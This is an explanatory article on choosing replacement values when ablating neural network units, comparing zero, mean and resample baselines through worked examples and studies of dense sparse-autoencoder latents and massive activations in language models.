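# How to switch off a neural network feature that is always active

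## What ablation measures, and why "off" needs a definition

Ablation is used to find out what a part of a trained neural network does. The experimenter overwrites one of the network's internal values while it processes an input, then compares the result with an undisturbed run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the procedure to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a behavioural deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce the behaviour. Unlike a lesion, which can simply destroy tissue, ablation must replace the removed value with another, because the network's arithmetic needs a number in every position. Zero is the obvious replacement for many parts of a network, but not for a part whose value never comes near zero. The choice of replacement can then change which parts of the network appear to matter.

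### The parts that researchers ablate

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes while it processes an input. Activations vary from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights. A unit is any part of the network whose activation an experimenter can overwrite, whether a single neuron or something much larger.

Much of the work concerns transformer language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel, where each component reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds its output back. These components include attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons),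 which transform the vector at each position separately. Because every output is added to the stream, any component can affect any later one. A unit can also be a direction in the residual stream, and its activation then measures how far the vector extends along that direction.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector f, whose entries, called latents, are never negative. Its decoder then computes the reconstruction W_dec f + b_dec, in the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). Each latent adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction in proportion to its value.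 The decoder bias b_dec is a constant vector added for every input. Training keeps most latents at zero on any given token, and researchers often interpret a latent as a feature of the model, such as a topic or a grammatical property.

### Overwriting one value and letting the rest run

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define ablating a unit as computing all earlier units as usual, setting the chosen unit to a replacement value (the baseline), and then computing all later units from the resulting inputs. The model's weights stay the same. The unit's importance is the difference in performance between the normal and ablated runs, for instance how far the model's predicted probabilities move.

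Since the rest of the network keeps running, the gap includes every downstream change that the ablation causes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured such changes in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the predicted token, and late MLP blocks that normally lower that token's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. So a small ablation effect may mean that a unit does little, or that other parts made up for its loss. Even when the effect is large, as Geiger and colleagues point out, an ablation can indicate whether a model uses a concept but does not describe how.

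### Where zero is a natural "off", and where it is not

A latent might have a value of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. Zero is then its most common value and its value when the feature is absent, and its mean is 0.1. At zero, the latent's direction adds nothing to the decoder's sum. Any reasonable definition of "off" therefore gives zero or a value within 0.1 of it. Setting the latent to zero puts it in its usual state, which the rest of the network already handles on most tokens.

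None of this carries over to an always-active unit, one whose activation stays away from zero on essentially all inputs. Some dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, are always active in this sense. If a unit moves between 9 and 11, the later layers never received a zero from it in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can convey "a strong idiosyncratic signal" to whatever reads it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already made the general point that removing a direction's influence means fixing its value so that it no longer depends on the input, but that fixing it at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically. That damage would be little evidence of what the direction normally does.

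Even sparse autoencoder researchers do not always use zero as the default "off" value. To remove the information along a latent's direction in the residual stream, Sun and colleagues set the value along that direction to the corresponding decoder bias.

### Offset, variation and three meanings of "off"

It helps to split the activation in two. Write

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where the offset μ is the unit's mean activation over some stated set of inputs and the variation δ(x) is what remains on the particular input x. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this decomposition for the output of an attention head and note that zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x). A unit that is usually at zero has little offset to lose. For an always-active unit the offset may be nearly the whole activation.

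"Switch it off" can mean at least three things. One is to remove the unit's entire contribution. An engineer who plans to delete a component wants to know what the network would do without it, and setting the unit to zero tests this because it removes both the offset and the variation. Park and colleagues chose zero for this reason when studying attention heads that emerge as a model is trained for mathematical reasoning. They wanted to see what happens when a group of heads is "completely turned off", and they treated a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

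Ablation can also measure what the network would do if the unit carried no information about the current input. Li and Janson formalise this as total ablation, which requires the baseline to be statistically independent of the input. Any constant meets this condition, including zero, the mean and 5,000, so the condition alone cannot determine which baseline to use. Researchers who ask this question usually want to remove the unit's variation and keep its offset, because a value that is the same on every input carries no information about which input the network is processing.

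The experimenter may instead want to set the unit to the value it has when a particular condition is absent. Suppose a unit has an activation of 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Its "off" value for plurality is 9, although the unit is hardly less active there. The same unit could have a different "off" value for the past tense. This ablation is deliberately partial, because the replacement should keep information about the rest of the input.

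### The baselines in use

Every baseline except zero depends on data. The reference distribution is the set of inputs from which the experimenter computes a mean or draws a replacement, and it determines what counts as offset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across this distribution and preserve what is constant. If all the reference sentences are in English, a unit's response to English is part of the offset, and the ablation preserves it. Adding French and German sentences makes some of that response vary across the distribution, so the ablation removes that part.

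A good reference distribution can be hard to build. Park and colleagues used mathematics problems that differed in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on competition problems, mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads cut the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads associated with the base model. They needed to distinguish the two groups, and mean ablation did not, which is part of why they used zero ablation instead.

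Li and Janson give formulas for zero, mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) calls the typical-value baseline "naive peak ablation", after the observation that a neuron's activations often cluster around one prominent peak.

| Baseline | What the experimenter writes in place of a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The unit's average activation over the reference distribution |
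| Typical value | The unit's most common activation, the peak of its histogram |
| Resample | The unit's activation on another input, picked at random from the reference distribution |
| Counterfactual | The unit's activation on a paired input that differs only in the information under study |
| Optimal constant | The constant that damages the model's output least |
| Distribution-matched | A value that makes the edited activations, taken together, resemble ones the model produces by itself |

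Some researchers add random noise to an activation instead. This preserves some of the information about the input, so it weakens a unit's signal without switching it off.

### A worked example with two units

Let a network's output be

y = a + 3b,

where a is 9 or 11 and b is −1 or 1, independently and with equal chances. The unit a is always active, with offset 10. The unit b has offset 0. Both have a variance of 1, and the output weighs b three times as heavily. As a measure of importance, take the mean squared change in y when the experimenter overwrites one unit and leaves the other alone.

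Zero ablation of a lowers y by 9 or 11, so the score for a, the average squared change in y, is (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Zero ablation of b changes y by 3 in either direction, so b scores 9. Mean ablation sets a to 10, which changes y by 1 in either direction, and the score for a drops to 1. The mean of b is zero, so its score stays at 9. Under resampling, the replacement for a matches the original half the time and differs from it by 2 the other half, so a scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The replacement for b also differs by 2 half the time, but b has a weight of 3, so y changes by 6 and b scores (0 + 36)/2 = 18.

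| Baseline | Mean squared change from ablating a | Mean squared change from ablating b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9 |
| Mean | 1 | 9 |
| Resample | 2 | 18 |

Every row describes the same network, but zero ablation makes a look about eleven times as important as b, while the other two baselines make b look nine times as important as a.

The general rule follows in one line. Let a unit with offset μ and variance σ² reach the output through a readout weight w, and let the experimenter replace it with a constant c. The output changes by w(c − μ − δ). Since δ averages to zero, the mean squared change is

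w²[(c − μ)² + σ²].

Setting c = 0 gives **w²(μ² + σ²)** for zero ablation, and c = μ gives **w²σ²** for mean ablation. The mean does the least damage of any constant in this linear setting. Li and Janson also note this, but warn that it can fail badly once the later computation is nonlinear. Resampling replaces c with a fresh draw from the unit's distribution. The draw's average squared distance from μ is σ², so the total is **2w²σ²**. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved the same result for the inputs of a statistical model. Replacing a variable with an independent copy raises the expected squared error by twice the variance of that variable's contribution. Their proof relies on the contributions adding up, as they do here.

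The factor of two comes from variation in the replacement values, and it appears only when the experimenter squares before averaging. McGrath and colleagues stress that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many insertions. For an input with a = 11, resampled values change y by −2 or 0, an average change of −1, which is the same change the mean produces. Averaging the outputs before squaring the change therefore gives 1 and 9 again, while squaring each change before averaging gives 2 and 18. Both methods rank the units the same way in this example.

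The score of 101 is meaningful if we want to measure a's whole contribution, since y would fall by about 10 without a. But the score also depends on where the network stores a constant. Suppose we define a new unit a′ = a − 10 and write the output as y = 10 + a′ + 3b. The output is the same for every input, but zero ablation now scores 1 instead of 101. Mean ablation and resampling give the same scores in both versions. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) explains that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. If the constant is zero, those biases stay the same.

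The condition-based reading gives different numbers again. Suppose a = 11 marks a plural subject and b = 1 marks a question. On plural sentences, switching plurality off moves a from 11 to 9 and changes y by 2, a squared change of 4. On questions, switching the question condition off moves b from 1 to −1 and changes y by 6, a squared change of 36.

By the formulas, zero and mean ablation should agree where offsets are small compared with the spread of the activations. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides a rough check in seven language models. Its experiment overwrote the 1% of units that respond most strongly to a given grammatical rule, first with zero and then with a mean, and measured the loss of accuracy each time. In the five models whose mean activations were very close to zero (around 0.0001 or less), the losses from the two methods correlated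 at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. GPT-2 is also older and smaller than the others, so the offset may not be the whole cause, but the lower correlation is consistent with the formulas.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often ablate many units at once to test whether a small set of units, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. The circuit is necessary if ablating it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else.

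A necessity test needs a control, because overwriting any large set of units does some harm. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of components, and counted only the loss of accuracy beyond that caused by ablating the random set. Most of their circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks passed, but passing was weak evidence of specialisation. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Their main experiments used zero ablation, and the conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

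The two-unit network suggests that the choice of baseline matters more when testing sufficiency. To test whether b alone is sufficient, the experimenter overwrites a. The output has a variance of 10, of which b supplies 9. With a set to its mean, the error is 1, so b reproduces 90% of the variation. With a set to zero, the error is 101, about ten times the output's variance, and b looks useless. The correlation between the ablated and original outputs is 0.95 in both cases, because correlation ignores constant shifts. In a deep network, however, a constant shift can push later units into a range where they respond differently.

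Offsets also accumulate faster than variations. Suppose we ablate 100 independent units like a, each with offset 10, variance 1 and a readout weight of 1. Replacing each unit with its mean gives an expected squared error of 100, the sum of the variances. Replacing each with zero gives 1,000,100, because the offsets add up to 1,000 before squaring and the variances add another 100. This is close to a worst case, since real offsets point in different directions and partly cancel. But a sufficiency test on a language model may overwrite nearly every unit outside a small circuit.

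## Why some units never come near zero

Zero ablation does the most damage to units with large offsets, so its results depend on how many such units a network has and what causes the offsets. Work on sparse autoencoders supports two explanations for these offsets. Some units represent signals in the language model that take a meaningful value on every token, while others hold a constant that the autoencoder could have stored elsewhere.

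### Firing often and staying away from zero

A latent fires on a token if its value there is above zero. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and say typical dense latents fire on 10% to 50%. Even at 50%, a latent is exactly zero on half of all tokens. Whether a unit is always active also depends on the size of its values. A latent that fires on every token, usually at 0.01 and occasionally at 10, is still near zero most of the time.

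In the two-unit example, the score is w²(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation and w²σ² for mean ablation. How often a unit is active limits the ratio between the two scores. If a unit is non-zero on a fraction p of tokens, μ² is at most p(μ² + σ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the zero-ablation score is at most 1/(1 − p) times the mean-ablation score. That limit is 1.11 for a unit that fires on 10% of tokens, 2 at 50% and 100 at 99%. For a latent that only just counts as dense, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters in this linear setting.

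How often a latent fires also depends on the inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that are specific to one language and fire on more than 10% of tokens in that language's corpus. Such a latent may fire rarely in a mixed corpus. On multiple-choice questions, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found a median firing frequency of 0.58 among latents that an existing method, HalluSAE, selects as predictive, and about 0.0013 among those its own method selects. Intervening on the frequent latents changed the model's answer scores more than intervening on the rare ones, but did not detectably correct more wrong answers. The paper calls the frequent latents "artifact-prone", which reflects an older suspicion that dense latents are by-products of training.

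### Dense latents in language models

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest latents in several autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The same two were the densest each time. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly towards the beginning. The ten densest latents often included two with nearly opposite directions. The paper conjectured that these were a failure of optimisation, in which one latent cancelled spurious activity in the other.

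Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the language model. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found the subspace that its dense latents span (all the vectors that can be made by scaling and adding their directions). They set the model's activations to zero within that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. The new autoencoder had very few dense latents, while the control still had many. This held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not make dense latents disappear; their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

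So the density comes from something in the residual stream. But the experiment removed both the offset and the variation in that subspace, so it doesn't show which one produced the dense latents. Offsets probably play some part, because a group of dense latents points almost exactly along the constant decoder bias. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, reports that the subspace reappears when training starts from a different random seed, but the individual latents within it change.

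Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | Which of a passage's main ideas is current |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token, some of which regulate output entropy (how spread out the predictions are) |
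| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most |

An alphabet latent for the letter R fires on 16% of tokens, and zero is a reasonable "off" value on the rest. But every token has a position, so a position signal has no natural "off" value. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model keeps position in a consistent direction because position is always relevant to the next prediction.

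Context-binding latents have no fixed meaning to switch off. The same latent might track casino facts in one document and healthcare in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and had a second language model judge which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

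The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Two latents on one line

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing each latent with every other one. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors by that of the decoder vectors, and they took a latent's highest product as its score. Two opposite latents have encoder and decoder similarities near −1, so their score is near 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in two types of autoencoder.

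The pairs arise because latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs one latent for each. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "sign splitting". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best possible autoencoder for a single varying quantity. Training penalises the total size of the latents' values, so when the penalty is small, the best bias is the median of the data. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise, the data fall on both sides of the median and the autoencoder needs two latents, each of which fires at most half the time.

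Suppose the activation x along some direction is spread evenly between 9 and 11. The bias supplies 10, one latent is max(x − 10, 0), and its partner is max(10 − x, 0). Each latent is zero half the time, but x never falls below 9.

Setting the first latent to zero lowers an activation of 10.8 to 10 and leaves one of 9.4 unchanged. The direction's average falls only from 10 to 9.75, and about 31% of its variance remains. So ablating one latent of a pair removes one side of the variation but leaves the direction active. Setting both latents to zero holds the direction at its original average of 10 on every token, which is mean ablation of the direction. To bring the direction to zero, the experimenter would also have to remove the bias along it.

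The pairing depends on the autoencoder's design. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) allows latents to be negative, and shows one that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This single latent represents both sides of a direction that would otherwise take a pair. According to Dorrell, the antipodal pairs disappear in autoencoders of this kind.

### How a large mean fixes what a latent does

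Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a different source of always-active latents. In some networks, a few dimensions of the activation vector have large and nearly constant values on every token. (Massive activations, by contrast, are extreme values at a few particular tokens.) The paper measures how severe this is with the ratio

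γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ lists the mean of each dimension, σ lists the standard deviation of each, and the bars denote the length of a vector.

Before training, the encoder gives each latent a random weight vector w of length 1. It computes w·x for an activation vector x and replaces negative results with zero. Splitting x into its mean and the remainder gives

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The term w·μ is the same for every input, and only w·(x − μ) depends on what the input contains.

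Simon and colleagues give the example of one dimension that stays near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension has a constant term of 10. The other dimensions together add variation with a standard deviation of about 1, so they almost never reach the −10 needed to bring the total down to zero, and the latent fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, the constant term is −10 and the latent never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that dimension respond to the input's content.

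The same reasoning gives the share of latents that never fire. Across latents, the constant terms follow a bell curve that is γ times as wide as the variation within a single latent. In 100,000 inputs, the largest variation is about 4.26 standard deviations if the variation is also bell-shaped. A latent whose constant term lies further below zero than that never fires, which gives a share of

Φ(−4.26/γ),

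where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 1, 20% when γ is 5 and 39% when γ is 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. By symmetry, the same share of latents fires on every input. At γ = 15, then, only about 22% of latents respond to the input at all. The outcome is more extreme in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents on each token. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the share that never fires approaches 99.2% as γ grows, because the same 64 latents win every time.

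Across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents whose encoder output was always negative. The formula overestimates this share in some layers of protein models, where rare but very large variations activate latents that it classifies as dead.

### What centring changes

Centring subtracts the mean activation μ before encoding, which removes the constant term w·μ. In ESM3, a protein model, centring cut the share of latents that never fired at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero, and in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Latents that fire on every input because of the same constant term should also become input-dependent.

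Without centring, the autoencoder can learn the mean through its bias, but slowly. In experiments on synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, the bias had absorbed only 50% to 70% of the mean after two million steps. The latents that pointed along the mean learned to reconstruct it much sooner. Until the bias learns the rest of the mean, those latents hold a constant that a centred autoencoder would keep in its bias.

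Some latents are therefore always active because of how the researcher built the autoencoder. Setting a mean-carrying latent to zero in the uncentred autoencoder removes part of the network's average activation. In the centred one, the bias holds that average, so setting a latent to zero removes only variation around it.

Centring does not remove every dense latent. In Dorrell's calculation, which already assumes the best possible bias, a quantity that varies on most tokens still gets two latents. Outliers may also matter less in language models. Simon and colleagues found low γ in GPT-2 and Pythia, where centring made little difference, but they did not test Gemma 2. Centring also leaves the original network unchanged, so a dimension that stays near 1,000 is still always active for anyone who ablates it directly.

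### Comparing offset with spread

Before choosing a baseline, a researcher can divide the size of a unit's offset by its standard deviation, r = |μ|/σ. In the linear setting, the zero-ablation score is exactly (1 + r²) times the mean-ablation score, so r predicts how much the two scores will differ.

| Unit | Offset | Standard deviation | r | Zero score ÷ mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent at 10 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
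| Latent at 10 on half of tokens, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| One latent of the pair between 9 and 11 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| The direction that the pair represents | 10 | 0.58 | 17 | 301 |

When r is well below 1, replacing with zero or the mean gives similar scores, so either will do. When r is well above 1, the researcher has to decide whether the offset is part of the contribution they want to measure. In the last two rows, each latent looks harmless by itself, but the direction has an offset 17 times its spread, so an antipodal pair needs a check on the whole direction.

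The offset and spread should come from the same reference distribution as the baseline. It also helps to plot a histogram, because a few extreme tokens can distort both measures. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model with such tokens, Simon and colleagues found that centring on the ordinary mean raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, reduced the share to zero. For a unit that is a whole vector, such as an attention head's output, γ replaces r. Simon and colleagues rescale every token's vector to a common size before computing γ, because unusually large vectors inflate the spread and hide the offset. In GPT-2, this rescaling raised γ by a factor of 2.5 in the median layer.

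## Replacing the activation with zero

Zero ablation removes both a unit's offset and its variation, so a large drop in performance can mean that later layers depend on the constant the unit supplies, that they use the information in its variation, or both. In the linear setting, zeroing a unit changes the output by −w(μ + δ) on each input. This change has a mean of −wμ and a variance of w²σ², so the two parts can be recovered by recording the signed change on every input. The usual score averages the squared changes, which gives w²(μ² + σ²) and mixes the two parts. In a deep network, even the signed changes don't separate them as cleanly, because a missing constant can alter how later layers respond to everything else. A better check is to run mean ablation as well.

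### How the result depends on the origin

The two-unit example showed that redefining a unit can change its zero-ablation score without changing the network's output. The general argument is short. Suppose the next layer computes

z = wa + b,

where b is its bias. Choose any constant c and define a new activation ã = a − c, so that a = ã + c. Then

z = wã + (b + wc).

The rewritten network passes on ã instead of a and adds wc to the next layer's bias. It computes the same z for every input, so it makes the same predictions. But setting ã to zero leaves z = b + wc, which is what the original network computes when a equals c. Since c can be any number, zero ablation in a suitably rewritten network is equivalent to setting a to any constant in the original, including its mean.

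Most other baselines shift with the unit. The mean of ã is μ − c, and the bias adds c back, so the next layer still receives μ. The search for an optimal constant covers every possible value in both versions, so it finds the same best state of the network.

| Baseline | Written in place of a | Written in place of ã | Value of a that the next layer in effect receives after the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
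| Zero | 0 | 0 | c |
| Mean | μ | μ − c | μ |
| Resample | a(x′) | a(x′) − c | a(x′) |
| Optimal constant | k | k − c | k |

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made the same argument about the pixels of an image. Saliency methods score how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0, changing only the first layer's biases so that both networks made identical predictions. Integrated gradients, a method that compares each image with a reference image, produced different saliency maps for the two networks when the reference was all zeros. The maps agreed when the reference was filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value had shifted by the same amount as the pixels.

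A reference computed from data can still fail. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, some pixels shifted and others did not, and the lowest-value reference no longer gave matching maps. To work under any constant shift, a reference has to move exactly as far as the data at each position, as a mean computed separately for each unit does.

Zeroing an attention head can have different effects in two versions of a transformer that make identical predictions. The head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, one from each token position it attends to, and the weights sum to 1. Some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed bias to every value vector, so the bias contributes the same constant to the head's output at every token, whatever the weights are. A programmer can move that constant into the bias of the whole attention layer without changing any prediction.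 After that change, zeroing the head no longer removes the constant.

This dependence on how the network is written is a serious problem if the aim is to rank components by how much information they carry, though it doesn't matter for deleting a component from that particular implementation.

### Massive activations

Language models contain an extreme example of a constant that the network needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the median. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. They appear in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

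These values vary little relative to their size. Across 100 sequences, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, a ratio of about 18. In the 13B version of the model, the ratio was about 88. A value of median size had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a ratio below 1.

The researchers overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They also measured average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, where guessing would score about 40%.

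| Replacement | 7B perplexity (WikiText) | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity (WikiText) | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Mean ablation shows that the variation in these values from one input to another contributes almost nothing. The model does depend on their average, which zero ablation also removes, so zero ablation alone would rank them among the most important values in the model.

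As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance did not drop. This rules out that zeroing any four values breaks the model. The comparison is weak, though, because zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing the original ones changes them by hundreds or thousands, so the mean-ablation result is much stronger evidence.

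The dimension is always active only at one kind of token, so its mean should be taken over tokens of that kind alone. If a dimension is 2,557 at one token of a long passage and zero at the other 4,095, its mean over the whole passage is 0.6. Replacing 2,557 with 0.6 would be practically the same as replacing it with zero.

After the massive activations appear, attention heads concentrate on the tokens that hold them and copy nearly the same information from those tokens at every later position. In effect, each attention layer adds a fixed vector to its output. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value vector in each head that could supply this constant directly. The model reached the same validation performance and developed no massive activations. This resembles the change of origin, except that it happened through training. The constant was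 now stored in parameters instead of an activation, so zeroing activations would not change it.

### What a wider set of models showed

The 2024 language-model ablations covered two models from one family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 18 models, each with and without the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. With that token present, 17 of the models had massive activations. The researchers computed separate means for starting tokens and for all others because the values differ greatly in scale between the two groups.

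| Model | Perplexity (WikiText) | After zero | After mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

With the beginning token present, replacing the activation with its mean again left perplexity on this text almost unchanged in every model. Without the token, the largest rise was about 6%, in Gemma-3 4B.

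The finding about zero did not generalise. Zeroing massive activations was catastrophic in six models, raised perplexity roughly 10 to 25 times in three more, and raised it by at most 11% in the remaining eight. Owen and colleagues conclude that massive activations are not always essential, and they found no clear way to tell in advance which ones are. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models whose massive activations appear and disappear abruptly and stay level in between, but Gemma-7B is an exception.

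The ratio of offset to spread could not have predicted this difference, because the damage also depends on the readout weight and everything downstream. Removing even a huge constant is harmless if later layers barely use it.

The worst cases also show that zeroing can do more than remove information about the input. A model that guessed uniformly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,768 for this version of Mistral. After zero ablation, Mistral's perplexity was about 800 times that, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

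A collapse shows that this model needs the ablated values, given weights that developed around them, but not that every model of this kind does. Moving the constant elsewhere can be difficult. When Owen and colleagues added the extra key and value vectors to a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, its largest activation was higher than without them (1,512 compared with 1,416). Combining the vectors with a method that rescales the weights during training reduced the maximum to 158, with average task accuracy of 52.0%, compared with 50.3% originally. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also suppressed massive activations by changing the model's design, without harming language modelling. They call the near-constant vectors that result from massive activations "implicit parameters".

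### Side effects through normalisation

Zeroing one value can change how the network processes all the others. Most current language models rescale each token's residual stream vector before passing it to an attention or MLP block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that a few massive activations almost completely determine this divisor.

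A token in LLaMA-2 7B can have a vector of 4,096 entries in which two are massive, at 2,557 and −1,507. These two alone give the vector a root mean square of about 46. If the remaining entries have a root mean square of 0.5, setting the two massive values to zero lowers the divisor from about 46 to 0.5, so every other entry reaches the next block about 90 times larger than usual. Replacing the massive values with their means leaves the divisor nearly unchanged.

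*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that such interventions on trained models often change both the length and the direction of a vector, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result.

Freezing the divisor is one way to isolate the effect of length. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did this for their nullspace latents, whose directions barely affect the model's scores for possible next tokens but account for much of the vector's length. Latents aligned with these directions made up 40% of all dense latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.

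The researchers removed the information along one such latent's direction at a time and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. Some of these ablations changed the entropy much more than ablations of 50 random control latents, and one latent stood out. Ablating it lowered the entropy, making the model more certain. When they repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen at its original value, the entropy changed substantially less.

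For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and a perpendicular part that does not affect them has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the second part reduces the length to 3, so normalisation makes the first part 5/3 times larger. If two candidate tokens had scores 1.2 apart, they are now 2.0 apart, and the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 77% to 88%. With the scale frozen, the gap stays at 1.2 and the probabilities do not change. In the real model, some of the effect remained after freezing, so normalisation probably accounts for most but not all of it.

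The side effect occurred in this experiment even though the replacement value was the decoder bias, not zero. Any replacement that changes a vector's length can cause it, but zero is especially likely to do so for an always-active unit with a large offset. To check for the effect, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once normally and once with the scale frozen, and compare the results.

### When zero is the right replacement

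Zero ablation matches plain deletion, and it is also easy to reproduce because it needs no reference distribution. Two labs that zero the same head in the same implementation perform the same intervention. If they replaced the head's output with its mean instead, they might get different results by averaging over different texts.

The argument that zero ablation is useful because it imitates deleting a unit is weaker when an engineer can add the unit's average contribution to the next layer's bias, which doesn't slow the smaller network. Zero ablation measures how much performance drops without that adjustment, and the drop may be far larger than necessary for an always-active unit.

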